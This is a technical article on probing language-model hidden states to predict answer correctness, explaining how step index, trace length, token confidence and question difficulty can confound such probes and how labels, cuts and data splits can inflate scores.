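# Position, length and confidence as confounds when probing reasoning states for correctness

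## What a correctness probe is and why simpler variables can imitate it

A correctness probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations, recorded while it works on a question, to estimate whether its answer will be right. Engineers train such probes to stop a model that has already reached a good answer or to flag an answer for checking, and researchers train them to study what a model represents about its own reasoning. In either case, a probe can score highly by responding to something as simple as how long the model has been working.

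### Hidden states, traces and probes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and every layer outputs a vector for it, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. The model multiplies the last layer's hidden state by a matrix, converts the result into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats the process with that token added to the text.

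Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) calls the reasoning from one attempt at a problem a trace, and the part of a trace up to a given step a prefix. The model samples its tokens partly at random, so repeated attempts at one question give different traces, and some may end in the right answer while others do not.

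A probe is a second, much smaller model that predicts some property from hidden states. The survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describes the linear kind, which gives each number in the hidden state one weight and adds up the results. To build a correctness probe, a researcher runs the language model on many questions and saves the hidden state h at a chosen point in each trace. Each trace then gets a label, 1 if its final answer matches the reference answer and 0 if not. The last step is to fit a logistic regression,

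p = sigmoid(w·h + b),

where w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The output p is the estimated probability that the answer is right. Fitting means adjusting w and b until p is high for the traces with label 1 and low for the others; the language model itself does not change. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far a state lies along it.

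*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this recipe in its usual current form, although its probes predict something other than whether the model's own answer is correct. It puts the hidden states on a common scale, penalizes large weights, and splits the questions into five groups so that each probe scores only questions it did not train on.

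Researchers keep probes this simple because a powerful classifier can learn the task by itself. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes an experiment in which Hewitt and Liang trained probes on random labels, which a probe could fit only by memorising them. The gap between accuracy on the real labels and on the random ones tended to be large for linear probes and small for nonlinear ones. This suggests that some of the nonlinear probes' accuracy came from memorisation and not from the hidden states.

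The usual score for a correctness probe is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen correct case above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Unlike accuracy, AUROC doesn't reward a probe for always predicting "correct". If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, that rule is 90% accurate but has an AUROC of 0.5. Because AUROC depends only on the ranking, researchers use the expected calibration error to measure how well the probabilities match actual success rates. It sorts predictions into bands by probability and averages the gap between predicted and actual success. When a well-calibrated probe gives probabilities of about 0.8, about 80% of those cases are correct.

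### States in written reasoning and in latent reasoning

Most correctness probes take their input from written reasoning, where every hidden state belongs to a token that a person can also read. Some models do part of their reasoning without writing it down. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, describe one common design as a loop. The model computes a hidden state at its last position, passes it through a function g (a learned map, or no change), and uses the result as its next input in place of a written token. After a set number of rounds, it writes the answer. Each hidden state fed back in this way is a latent thought. The term latent reasoning model also covers models that send each token through the same layers several times.

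Four such models recur in the literature on probing.

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) presents Coconut, which feeds a model's last hidden state back as the next input. Training starts from written reasoning and replaces the written steps with latent thoughts in stages. In most of the experiments, every question gets the same number of latent thoughts.

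*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains one model in two roles, one that writes out its reasoning and one that produces six latent thoughts. The training makes the hidden states of the two roles more similar at the token just before the answer, so that information from the written reasoning transfers to the latent role.

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) introduces Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that repeats a block of four layers on each token. The number of repeats varied randomly during training, averaging about 32, so a user can choose how many to run.

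*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Ouro, a model with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameter versions that applies its whole stack of layers up to four times per token. After each pass, a learned gate estimates whether to stop, so the model can use fewer passes on easy tokens.

Huginn and Ouro still produce text, so each of their hidden states has both a position in the text and a pass number. In Coconut and CODI, the latent thoughts come between the question and the answer, with no accompanying text to check.

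### A typical result

The best-known claim for correctness probes comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*. They tested six open reasoning models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on three sets of mathematics problems and one set of logic problems. A long trace often contains several attempts at an answer, so they split each trace into chunks at words such as "wait" and "alternatively". Gemini 2.0 Flash then extracted the intermediate answer from each chunk and checked it against the true one. The probe predicted whether each intermediate answer was correct from the last-layer hidden state at the chunk's final token. It could be a small two-layer network, but hyperparameter search often selected a linear probe.

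Zhang and colleagues summarise the results as AUROC above 0.7 everywhere and calibration error below 0.1, but their tables include some exceptions. One model's probe reached an AUROC of only 0.67 on the logic problems, and a few calibration errors are higher than 0.1, up to 0.14 on AIME, a hard mathematics competition whose test set here had only 30 problems. The probe on a 32-billion-parameter model had an AUROC above 0.9 on AIME. Overall, the probes ranked answers well and were mostly well calibrated on the kind of problem they had trained on.

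The same study also tested how early the signal appears. For one 8-billion-parameter model on the MATH benchmark, it took hidden states at the end of each paragraph and trained a probe to predict whether the next intermediate answer would be right. Accuracy peaked at 79% at the end of a chunk. It was 14% lower a tenth of the way through, 10% lower at the midpoint and 5% lower just before the end. These figures are hard to interpret because about 77% of that model's chunks on MATH held a correct answer, so always predicting "correct" would have come close to the peak. But the AUROC, which a high base rate does not inflate, also rose towards the end of the chunk. The probe could partly predict correctness before the model had fully stated an answer.

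Finally, they used the probe to stop the reasoning early, at the first intermediate answer whose score passed a threshold. At a threshold of 0.85, the model used about 24% fewer tokens and got 88.2% of the problems right, compared with 88.6% without early stopping. At 0.9, it used 19% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. Always stopping after a fixed number of chunks gave about 82.5% accuracy, while the probe gave 87.4% with the same number of tokens.

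Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models "do encode a notion of correctness yet fail to exploit it". The savings are real, and the comparison with the fixed stopping rule shows that the probe does more than count chunks, but the conclusion about encoding goes beyond what the experiments show. The main text compares the probe with that rule and with a probe on a non-reasoning model, but not with a classifier that sees only the length of the trace, the probabilities of its tokens or the difficulty of the question. Predicting correctness early doesn't rule out difficulty as the explanation, because the model has the question from its first token. A probe that had learned only to recognise hard questions would also predict failure long before the answer appeared.

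### Why difficulty, length and confidence move together

When a question is hard for a model, the model tends to write more, because it tries several approaches and rechecks its steps. It also tends to spread its probability over more candidate tokens, which lowers its token confidence (the log-probability it gave to the tokens it produced), and it gets the answer wrong more often. Question difficulty, meaning how likely the model is to fail the question regardless of what happens in a particular trace, can produce all three effects without any of them causing the others. Trajectory length (the total number of tokens or steps) and token confidence then predict correctness even if nobody has read the reasoning. The step index, the point in the trace where the researcher took the state, also predicts correctness if the states come from different depths and answers late in a trace fail more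 often than early ones.

Each of these variables is a confound because it is related to both the hidden state and correctness, so a probe can score well by reading the variable instead of correctness itself. The model computes its token probabilities from the last-layer hidden state, so that state necessarily contains information about confidence. The model also receives the order of its tokens as part of its input, and the question stays in its context throughout. A linear probe has thousands of weights and can use any of these quantities that varies along a single direction in the hidden state.

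There is good evidence that longer solutions go with harder problems. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) took 500 problems from each of two mathematics benchmarks and measured a problem's difficulty for one model by the share of other models that got it wrong. Solution length had a rank correlation with difficulty of 0.57 on one benchmark and 0.49 on the other. Disagreement among a model's answers to seven rewordings of the same problem correlated with difficulty about as strongly, while average uncertainty over single tokens had a much weaker correlation of about 0.25. The link between length and difficulty also held among problems the model had solved, so failed attempts alone don't explain it. Difficulty for a population of models is close to one model's own failure rate but not identical to it, and the correlations don't establish the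 direction of causation.

A probe can score well by detecting only question difficulty. In an invented example, half the questions in a test are easy and the model gets 90% of them right, while it gets 30% of the hard half right. A probe that only separates easy questions from hard ones then has an AUROC of 0.81. Three quarters of the correct traces come from easy questions and seven eighths of the incorrect ones from hard questions, so the probe orders about 66% of random correct-incorrect pairs correctly and ties on another 31%, which count half. This would look like a strong result in most papers. But in a within-question comparison, which pairs correct and incorrect traces of the same question, the probe's AUROC is exactly 0.5 because it gives both traces the same score.

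*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who never looks at a student's work and predicts failure on every difficult problem. Most of those predictions will come true.

A reasoning trace can be long or low in confidence because the question is hard, but also because the reasoning went wrong. One mistake on an easy question can lead the model into a long, hesitant search for the error, so length and low confidence are then effects of bad reasoning. Removing everything correlated with length therefore also removes some evidence of bad reasoning. If a probe's signal disappears once length is held fixed, the probe may have detected only length, or it may have detected a reasoning fault that also made the trace longer.

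### What a good AUROC can support

Researchers use a high AUROC to support claims of different strengths. The weakest claim is that the probe predicts correctness on questions like those in the test set. A high score on unseen questions is enough to support this, whatever the probe responds to.

A stronger claim is that the probe predicts correctness better than surface features do, meaning anything measurable without hidden states, such as length, token confidence or the words in the trace. Subhnil and colleagues tested this on two Qwen3 reasoning models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their probe, a small transformer rather than a linear classifier, had an AUROC of 0.81 on both. A classifier that saw only eleven features of the text, including how often the model checked or reversed itself, reached 0.78 and 0.77. An AUROC of 0.81 is good, but the probe's lead, though statistically clear,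 was smaller than the 0.05 they had set in advance as the minimum to count as using information in the hidden states.

The most ambitious claim is that the probe reads a content-bearing signal, meaning information that is specific to the reasoning and remains when step index, length, confidence and question are all held fixed. People usually mean this when they say that a model "encodes" whether its reasoning is right.

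Kirin trained a linear probe on a version of Ouro, using the first 48 tokens of its reasoning on synthetic logic questions, before any answer appeared. The probe had an AUROC of 0.758, while token confidence had 0.515. On a second, harder set of 1,164 questions, Kirin combined simple measures like confidence with facts about each question, such as its length and the number of proof steps it needed. Together these reached 0.681, and the probe reached 0.683. Adding the hidden states to the simple measures raised the score by about 0.05, with an interval that just included zero. However, when the probe compared a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, it gave the correct one the higher score 74% of the time, so its scores reflected more than question difficulty. A simple classifier on the words of those 48 tokens did just as well on this comparison, so the information was also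 in the visible text.

Which claim matters depends on how the probe is used. A monitor that passes doubtful answers to a person or a larger model may need only the prediction. If it works by detecting hard questions, those are still worth passing on. Comparing it with simple measures such as token count still helps show whether it is worth building, since those measures don't require access to the model's internals. But a difficulty detector doesn't help a system that samples several answers to a question and keeps the best one, because that system needs scores that differ between answers to the same question.

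A monitor also has to work on new sets of questions, so it matters why its probe succeeds. The relation between length and failure, or between confidence and failure, can differ from one set of problems to another. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and found that its calibration error rose from 0.05 on GSM8K to 0.25 on AIME, while its AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.69. A probe that relies on dataset-specific patterns would behave like this, but so might a probe that reads the reasoning itself and is applied to an unfamiliar kind of reasoning.

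A claim about representation can be false even when the probe predicts well. If the hidden state carries only the difficulty of the question, for example, then the claim that the model encodes the correctness of its reasoning is false. Supporting that claim requires a signal that reflects the content of the reasoning and remains after the rival explanations have been fairly tested.

Even if a probe finds a signal that carries content, the model may not use it. Belinkov points out that the probe is trained separately from the model, so the probe's success cannot show that the model relies on the same information. Barez and colleagues note that a hidden state can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. In latent reasoning models, Aswal and colleagues looked for two patterns that earlier work had treated as signs of reasoning in latent thoughts: a step-by-step search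 through a graph in Coconut, and intermediate results of arithmetic in CODI. Both patterns also appeared in a control model that had learned placeholder tokens in place of the latent thoughts, and so could not feed its hidden states back.

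## Choosing the labels, the data split and the point at which to read

Before fitting a correctness probe, a researcher decides where in each trace to read the hidden state, which answers to label correct, and which traces to hold back for testing. Any of these decisions can make the label correlate with position or length. A better classifier or a stricter significance test can't remove that correlation, because it is in the data.

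### Reading after the model has answered

An obvious place to read the hidden states is just before the model's final-answer line. Kirin did this in early versions of the Ouro study, on synthetic logic questions that give a few facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The prompt told the model to end with a final-answer line. Kirin cut each trace at the first final-answer marker and averaged the hidden states over everything before it.

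A later audit covered 1,557 responses to 510 of these questions, all with an answer that a program could extract. In 871 of them (56%), the model had stated the correct conclusion before the cut and then repeated it on the answer line. A probe on such a trace may be checking a finished answer, which is useful but isn't a forecast. Kirin therefore dropped the earlier description of the test as "strictly pre-answer".

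The same cut could also come too early. The model often wrote an empty final-answer template before it began to reason, and the cut then removed all the reasoning. The rule therefore placed the reading point after the conclusion in some traces and before the first step in others, depending only on how the model formatted its text.

A stated answer can influence a model more than all the reasoning before it. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) corrupted steps in written solutions to 300 grade-school problems, gave the solutions back to a 3-billion-parameter model and measured how much accuracy dropped. Corrupting the last third of a solution lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points when the solution ended with a sentence stating the answer, but by only 4 points when that sentence was removed first. The effect shrank towards zero in a 32-billion-parameter model, and the experiment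 measured behaviour, so it doesn't directly show what hidden states contain. Still, it gives good reason to suspect any measurement taken after the answer has appeared.

### Cuts that depend on the label

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Kirin tried to exclude the correct answer by cutting the text at the final-answer marker or just before the reference number first appeared, whichever came first. But the label came from comparing the model's answer with that same number, so the reading point depended on the label.

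Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 42. A correct trace is cut where 42 first appears, probably as the last calculation finishes. A trace that ends in 36 may never contain 42, so it runs on to the answer marker and includes the wrong conclusion. Incorrect traces therefore tend to be longer at the cut, and a probe can separate the two groups by length alone. In this test, three length features, including the number of tokens before the cut, had an AUROC of 0.687. This is poor evidence that long solutions fail more often, because the cut by itself would produce a similar relation.

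Any rule that uses the reference answer to choose the reading point has this fault, even if it finds answers accurately. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026), a study of how one model's reasoning helps another, looked for the earliest segment of a trace that states the correct answer. For competition problems with integer answers, it searched for the exact number. For two other benchmarks, it used a separate language model as a judge, with instructions not to solve the task or piece together an answer from scattered parts. This method suits a study of when a text reveals the right answer, but in a probe study it would cut only the traces that mention the right answer, most of which are correct. A probe study needs a detector that finds any stated answer, right or wrong.

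### Reading the wrong token

Sometimes the software reads a different token from the one the researcher chose. To process several traces at once, a program often adds filler tokens to the front of the shorter ones so that all have the same length. If a trace gets 300 filler tokens, its 5,000th real token moves to position 5,300. Subhnil and colleagues stored the positions without filler and didn't shift them, so each read fell too early by the amount of filler, up to 512 tokens. Their steps were at least 400 tokens long. The read for the final step landed inside that step for only 51.0% of traces from the 4-billion-parameter model and 51.6% from the 8-billion-parameter one, and in an earlier step for the rest.

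They disclosed the slip but did not re-score any result, so their scores at the final step, including the AUROC of 0.81, come from reads at different positions. Those positions also depend on length, because the shorter a trace was compared with the others in its batch, the more filler it got and the further back the read fell. It's unclear whether this raised or lowered the scores. Subhnil and colleagues think noise in their labels did more than the misplaced reads to limit their attempt to locate the failing step.

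Comparing the token at each stored position with the intended one is a quick check for this. Kirin also compared hidden states from one pass over a whole trace with those from a separate pass over the shortened text, and they matched exactly in all 24 checks.

A length limit on the probe's input can cause a similar problem. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, trained probes to tell which of two replies in a conversation a person had preferred. The two texts in a pair differed only in the last reply, but the software kept the first 384 tokens and dropped the rest. This made the texts identical in 615 of 8,000 test pairs. Another 34 pairs were already identical, and the scoring rule counted all 649 as errors. Giving these ties half credit raised accuracy from 56.5% to 60.6%. When the relevant information is at the end of a text, truncation should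 remove the beginning.

### Labels that record the token budget

Researchers cap the number of tokens a model may generate, and a trace that hits the cap often has no answer. If the grader marks such traces wrong, a trace is labeled 1 only when it reaches a correct answer within the cap.

Kirin reran the GSM8K test on 600 other problems with four answers each. Under the original limit of 224 new tokens, 60.6% of answers counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the parseable answers were correct. The original protocol mislabelled 747 of the 2,400 answers as wrong, about four in five of all the answers it had labelled wrong.

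These numbers allow a rough estimate of how well a probe could do without detecting any mistakes. Suppose the token limit caused all 747 errors, and the probe responds only to whether a solution will finish within 224 tokens. It would rank every answer labelled correct above those 747. At worst, it would give the remaining 199 or so, which were really wrong, the same score as the correct answers. Its AUROC would therefore be at least 0.89.

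A probe could plausibly get this information from hidden states. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trained linear probes to predict how many tokens a model still had to write, and compared their error with that of always guessing the median. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's error ranged from 4% to 82% of the baseline's, depending on the dataset. The 82% came from trivia questions, so the signal is sometimes weak. Kirin similarly found that hidden states predicted, with an AUROC of 0.713, which answers to the logic questions would be unparseable. Most of those answers had run out of tokens.

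Dropping the unfinished traces removes the false labels but introduces a selection effect. Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, point out that accuracy among finished answers is measured on a group that changes with the token budget. As an example, they give three attempts by one 8-billion-parameter model at the same competition problem. One reached the correct answer after 1,478 tokens, and another reached a wrong answer after 3,032. The third was still testing possible factors when it hit the cap of 4,096, so nobody knows whether it would have been right.

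Jiang and colleagues treat correct, incorrect and unfinished as separate outcomes and use a method from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last. In their model, a finished answer contributes the probability of ending at that length with that result. An unfinished answer contributes only the probability of running past the length cap, so it adds information about length without requiring a guess about whether it would have been correct. A probe study can keep the three outcomes separate without using the whole model, so that unfinished traces aren't labelled as failures.

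How much a token cap matters depends on what the study measures. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), a study of how reliably researchers can label questions as difficult, raised its cap from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens. The share of truncated answers fell from 9.6% to 3.2%, and truncation had caused almost all the failures to extract an answer at the shorter cap. The set of questions selected by difficulty hardly changed. The overlap between the sets at the two caps (shared questions divided by all questions in either set) was 0.90, compared with 0.88 between two runs at the same cap. Truncation is a greater risk for a correctness probe, because the probe trains on a label for each individual trace.

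A grading rule can also make the label depend on surface features of the answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked models to write the conclusions of logical arguments and graded them in two ways. One rule counted keywords shared with the true conclusion, and the other used two strong language models as judges. 15.7% of answers were correct under the keyword rule and 5.5% under the judges' strict standard. With keyword labels, a probe had an AUROC of 0.856 on material unlike its training data. Ten features of the visible answer, such as length and completeness, reached 0.870, so the probe's score doesn't establish a robust internal signal. The keyword rule depends partly on the surface of the text, so anything correlated with that surface can predict the label, and testing on new material doesn't expose the problem.

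Some grading errors do less damage. Subhnil and colleagues found that their grader had rejected some correct answers, such as "true" where the reference answer was "yes", but correcting these labels raised the probe's AUROC by at most 0.004. They had also labelled answers as incorrect when the grader couldn't parse them. These made up at least a tenth of the incorrect traces, but the main pattern of missed errors remained after removing them.

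### Splitting by question

Traces of the same question resemble one another, and often they are all correct or all incorrect. If some are in the training data and others in the test data, a probe can recognise the question and repeat its label. The same applies to states from one trace. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* keeps all of a question's states in the same fold because of this correlation.

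Kirin has described how this leak inflated the accuracy in the earlier work on preferred replies. A linear probe was given the difference between the hidden states of the two replies. Each pair supplied two rows, the difference and its negative, with opposite labels, so a random split by row could put one in training and the other in the test. Since the probe had no constant term, fitting one row guaranteed the right answer on the other. The probe's measured accuracy was 84.5%, but it was 61.5% after the data were split by pair and the truncation fault was also removed.

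A second probe in that work scored each reply by itself, and the leak had the opposite effect, lowering its accuracy. For 74% of test replies, the training data contained the other reply in the pair, which had the same conversation and the opposite label. The probe tended to repeat the label it had learned for that conversation, so its accuracy was 21.75%, far below chance. Kirin had published this result as evidence that the model stores preference only as a comparison between replies, but withdrew it after splitting the data by pair, which gave an accuracy of 54.9%.

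The leak can have a much smaller effect in a large study. Subhnil and colleagues trained their probe with a split by trace and with a split by problem. In the split by trace, 97.6% of validation traces shared a problem with a training trace, but the AUROC was about 0.817 for both models, compared with 0.814 and 0.809 in the split by problem. They had 144,000 traces for each model, usually four per problem, which probably left little to gain from memorising individual problems. Even so, the leak would have changed one of their conclusions. They measured how much more often the probe missed failures caused by a single fatal step than failures that another attempt could have fixed, and counted only differences of at least 0.08. For the smaller model, the difference was 0.085 in the split by trace and 0.037 in the split by problem.

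Splitting by question works only if the identifiers distinguish questions. In the Ouro study, 195 mathematics items had identifiers built from row numbers that repeated across parts of the dataset, so some groups crossed the split. An earlier version reported an accuracy of 0.669 for ranking candidate answers, which fell to 0.627 without those items. Kirin also found that a standard routine for splitting by group left the order of equally large groups to chance. The interval for one main result excluded zero in 16 of 31 random orders. Saving the assignment of questions to folds before the analysis prevents this variation.

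Some datasets need to be split by a unit larger than the question. Villuri and colleagues used 30 logical structures, each written out in 20 subject areas, and held out a whole structure at a time. Otherwise a probe could have learned a structure from one subject and recognised it in another.

Probes that compare two traces can also pick up the order in which they appear. Kirin trained a small network to choose between two replies shown in random order, but tested it with the preferred reply always first, and reported 95.2% accuracy. A rerun of this test gave 94.9%, and accuracy fell to 19.2% when the replies were swapped. In about three quarters of pairs, the network chose whichever reply came first.

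If s(a, b) is the score for reply a shown before reply b, then

½[s(a, b) − s(b, a)]

is the part that depends on content, and the same expression with a plus sign is the part that depends on order. Using only the content part, accuracy was 64.7%. Kirin had previously swapped 100 pairs and found that the scores moved in opposite directions, which seemed reassuring. But that check can't detect a constant added to every score. The cure is to score both orders, or to use a linear probe on the difference between two hidden states with no constant term, whose score simply changes sign when the two trade places.

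### An answer-free protocol

Kirin generated fresh questions for a new version of the logic test, and fixed the detector and all thresholds before any data existed. This procedure deals with most of the faults above, and other studies can copy it.

The probe reads the same number of generated tokens from every trace, and that number is chosen without looking at any correctness label. Kirin used the longest prefix at which at least 75% of the training traces had not yet stated an answer. This was 48 tokens on the logic questions and 96 on GSM8K, but only 32 for another version of Ouro, which tended to answer sooner. Because all the prefixes are the same length, the number of tokens so far can't separate correct traces from incorrect ones. A longer prefix would give the probe more reasoning but leave fewer usable traces.

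The reading point includes the layer, which the researcher should choose without using the test questions. Villuri and colleagues chose it separately inside each training fold. Subhnil and colleagues compared layers within groups of similar difficulty. They used the middle steps of their traces because early steps mostly reflect the question and the last step may already contain the answer.

Next, a detector removes every trace that states an answer before the cut. Kirin's detector flagged boxed answers, options that followed a final-answer marker or a phrase such as "the answer is", and the question's statement when it was asserted after a word like "therefore". It did not flag restated lists of options or empty templates. It did not use the correct answer, so it treated right and wrong conclusions alike.

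Then a person reads a sample of the remaining prefixes before opening any labels. Kirin read 20, and none stated an answer. The detector had missed one format, a final-answer heading in bold type, which appeared in 15 of the 1,339 answers that passed. Removing those 15 barely changed the result, but a sample of 20 has only about a one-in-five chance of catching a fault that rare. For a 95% chance of catching a fault that occurs in one answer per hundred, a person would need to read about 300 prefixes. Reading can also reveal problems that a detector isn't designed to find. In the version of Ouro with the 32-token cut, most of the 20 prefixes contained no reasoning because the model was still adding invented options to the list in the prompt.

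The label should come from the first final answer in the trace. Models often keep writing after they have answered, and Kirin's old parser took the last answer it found, which depends partly on the token limit. Relabelling by the first answer changed 77 of 1,745 labels and left 29 incorrect answers in the held-out data, one fewer than the minimum Kirin had set in advance. Researchers should therefore settle the labelling rule before collecting the data.

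A study should report how many traces hit the token limit and how many have no label. In Kirin's first set of fresh logic questions, 26.5% of answers reached the limit of 448 tokens and 22.7% were unparseable. On the harder second set, 36.3% reached the limit. For the other version of Ouro, 62.5% of answers reached it and only 47.2% received a label, so the result for that version covers less than half of its answers.

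Truncation rates vary with the questions and the model, so one overall rate isn't enough. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) gave eight models a limit of 32,768 tokens. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, fewer than 1% of traces reached that limit. On the harder AIME problems, the rate was between 6.8% and 11.4% for the four reasoning models and between 0.3% and 6.8% for the others.

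## Checking whether the probe reads the step index

A linear probe can easily read the step index from a hidden state. If correct and incorrect traces differ in length, a correctness probe can therefore score well just by telling early states from late ones.

### How clearly hidden states show position

Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, tested three reasoning models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They collected one trace per model for each of about 25,000 mathematics questions and divided the tokens of each trace into ten equal bins by position. They then trained linear probes to predict a token's bin from its hidden state. The best probe, on a middle layer of the largest model, chose the right bin 35.9% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, and its average error was about one bin.

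Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues kept all traces longer than 16,000 tokens out of training. On those traces, the same probe's accuracy fell to 21.2%, and for the 1.5-billion-parameter model it fell from 30.7% to 13.1%, close to guessing. A probe that relies on the raw token count would behave like this. If token 5,000 usually comes about halfway through the training traces, the probe will also place it halfway through a 30,000-token trace, although it belongs in the second bin. They caution that their bins can reflect token position and expected length as well as real progress in the reasoning.

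However, models may have access to more than a token count. When the same researchers fine-tuned models to write progress estimates into their reasoning, the best model was off by an average of 16 percentage points on mathematics problems, which was better than dividing the current token count by a typical trace length. In *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025) also monitor how far a model has got in its thinking phase and use the signal to change how long that phase lasts.

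The number of a reasoning step can also be read from the hidden state. Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, had three versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solve grade-school problems in steps headed "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on. They took the hidden state just before each heading and trained one linear classifier per step to separate that step from the others. Accuracy for the first two steps was above 0.99 from the second layer onwards. Accuracy for steps 3 to 5 was lower in the early layers but passed 0.90 in deeper ones.

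Some of this is trivial, because the state before "Step 1" normally sits at the end of the prompt, and by the fourth step the text already contains three numbered headings. The transfer tests are more informative. Sun and colleagues applied the same classifiers, without retraining, to answers from a prompt that asked for no particular format, using the states at paragraph breaks, line ends and similar boundaries. Accuracy at the best layer for each step was between 0.83 and 0.93. Classifiers trained on one version of the model mostly stayed above 0.90 on the other two, and those trained on grade-school problems reached at least 0.85 on harder mathematics and on general-knowledge questions.

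The correct label for each of these yes-or-no classifiers is usually "no", so accuracies in the 0.80s are less impressive than they look. Still, the step signal transferred much better than the correctness signal in the same study. The AUROC of a correctness classifier fell from 0.87 on the grade-school problems to 0.73 on harder mathematics and 0.60 on the free-format answers.

A probe can pick up position even from a network that has learned nothing. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) uses probes to detect which of an AI agent's actions depend on earlier ones. A probe on a network with random weights had an AUROC of 0.755. A classifier given only positions scored 0.792, so position was enough to explain the result. At the random network's first layer, the probe scored 0.533, about chance. The signal appeared only in deeper layers,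 because every layer mixes in information about token order.

### How position turns into a correctness signal

A study usually has many hidden states per trace but only one label, for the final answer. Subhnil and colleagues, whose correctness probe reads a trace step by step, take the common approach of giving every step the label of its trace. This makes sense for estimating, from a partial trace, the chance that the final answer will be correct. But it also makes the label correlate with the step index when wrong traces run longer than right ones.

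Suppose a model produces 100 correct traces of 4 steps each and 100 wrong traces of 10 steps each, and a researcher pools all 1,400 states. Now score each state only by how early it comes, with no regard to its content. A correct state is equally likely to come from any of steps 1 to 4, and a wrong one from any of steps 1 to 10. A correct state at step i ranks above the wrong states at steps i+1 to 10 and ties with those at step i. With ties counted as half, its chance of ranking higher is

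(10 − i)/10 + 1/20,

which averages 0.80 over the four steps. The pooled AUROC is therefore 0.80. At any one step from 1 to 4, all 200 traces get the same score and the AUROC is 0.50. From step 5 onwards only wrong traces remain, so there is nothing to rank.

More generally, if every correct trace has a steps and every wrong one has b steps, with b at least as large as a, this score has a pooled AUROC of 1 − a/(2b). It is 0.50 when the lengths are equal, as they are in a model that uses a fixed number of latent thoughts. Real gaps in length are often much smaller than in the example. *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) compares a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's traces of a single competition problem. The wrong traces averaged 42,500 tokens and the correct ones 35,300. If every trace had the average length for its group, the formula would give 0.58. This modest effect arises within one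 question, so holding the question fixed doesn't remove the problem if the researcher still pools states from different steps.

Using only the last state of each trace doesn't remove the step-index confound either. In the example, the last state is at step 4 in every correct trace and step 10 in every wrong one, so the step index separates them perfectly. The step index of the last state is just the trajectory length.

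### Long traces supply more training rows

In the worked example, half of the traces are wrong, but 1,000 of the 1,400 rows of training data (71%) come from wrong traces. A probe that learned nothing from the hidden states would therefore predict "correct" with probability 0.29, even though half of the traces are correct.

Subhnil and colleagues work out what a probe learns from such data. They call the distribution in which each trace counts once per step the step-weighted law, written Q. With enough data and a flexible enough probe, the output at step t approaches

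E_Q[Y | h₁, …, h_t],

where Y is the label and h₁ to h_t are the hidden states so far. In words, it is the share of correct labels among all the rows with the same hidden states up to that point.

If the hidden states identify the prefix exactly, the extra weight of long traces does no harm. Each trace that passes through a given prefix supplies one row there, so the share of those traces that succeed is the true chance of success from that point. But a hidden state from one or two layers may not encode the whole prefix. The probe then averages over prefixes with similar hidden states, and long traces count for more in that average.

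Training on these rows also rewards a probe for finding the step index. In the example, a probe that can't tell the steps apart has to predict 0.29 everywhere, while one that can will predict 0.50 at steps 1 to 4 and 0 afterwards, which fits the data much better. The probe that Subhnil and colleagues trained doesn't need to find the step index in the hidden states, because a learned position embedding supplies it.

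Weighting each row by one over the number of steps in its trace makes every trace count once, which brings the average in the example back to 0.50. The AUROC of the "earlier is better" score is still 0.80, because all correct rows share one weight and all wrong rows share another. Drawing one random state from each trace also fixes the weighting but not the ranking. Only comparing states at the same step removes the advantage a score can get from the step index.

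### A high score after four tokens

One way to get such a comparison is to read every trace after the same number of tokens. David (2025) did this in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, using 1,500 problems from the MATH benchmark, half from its two easiest levels and half from its two hardest. The main model, Qwen3-8B, solved 85.1% of the easy half and 32.1% of the hard half. At each of ten prefix lengths, from 4 to 512 tokens, David pooled the final-layer states of the last four tokens and trained a linear probe to predict whether the eventual answer would be right.

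The probe had an AUROC of 0.84 after only four tokens, which David takes as evidence that a model assesses its own chances almost immediately. But after four tokens the hidden state mostly reflects the question, and a rule based only on whether a problem came from the easy or the hard half would have an AUROC of 0.77 on this set. Within each half, the probe's AUROC was 0.77 on easy problems and 0.72 on hard ones, so it picked up something beyond the split. That could still be difficulty, because each half mixes two difficulty levels and problems differ within a level.

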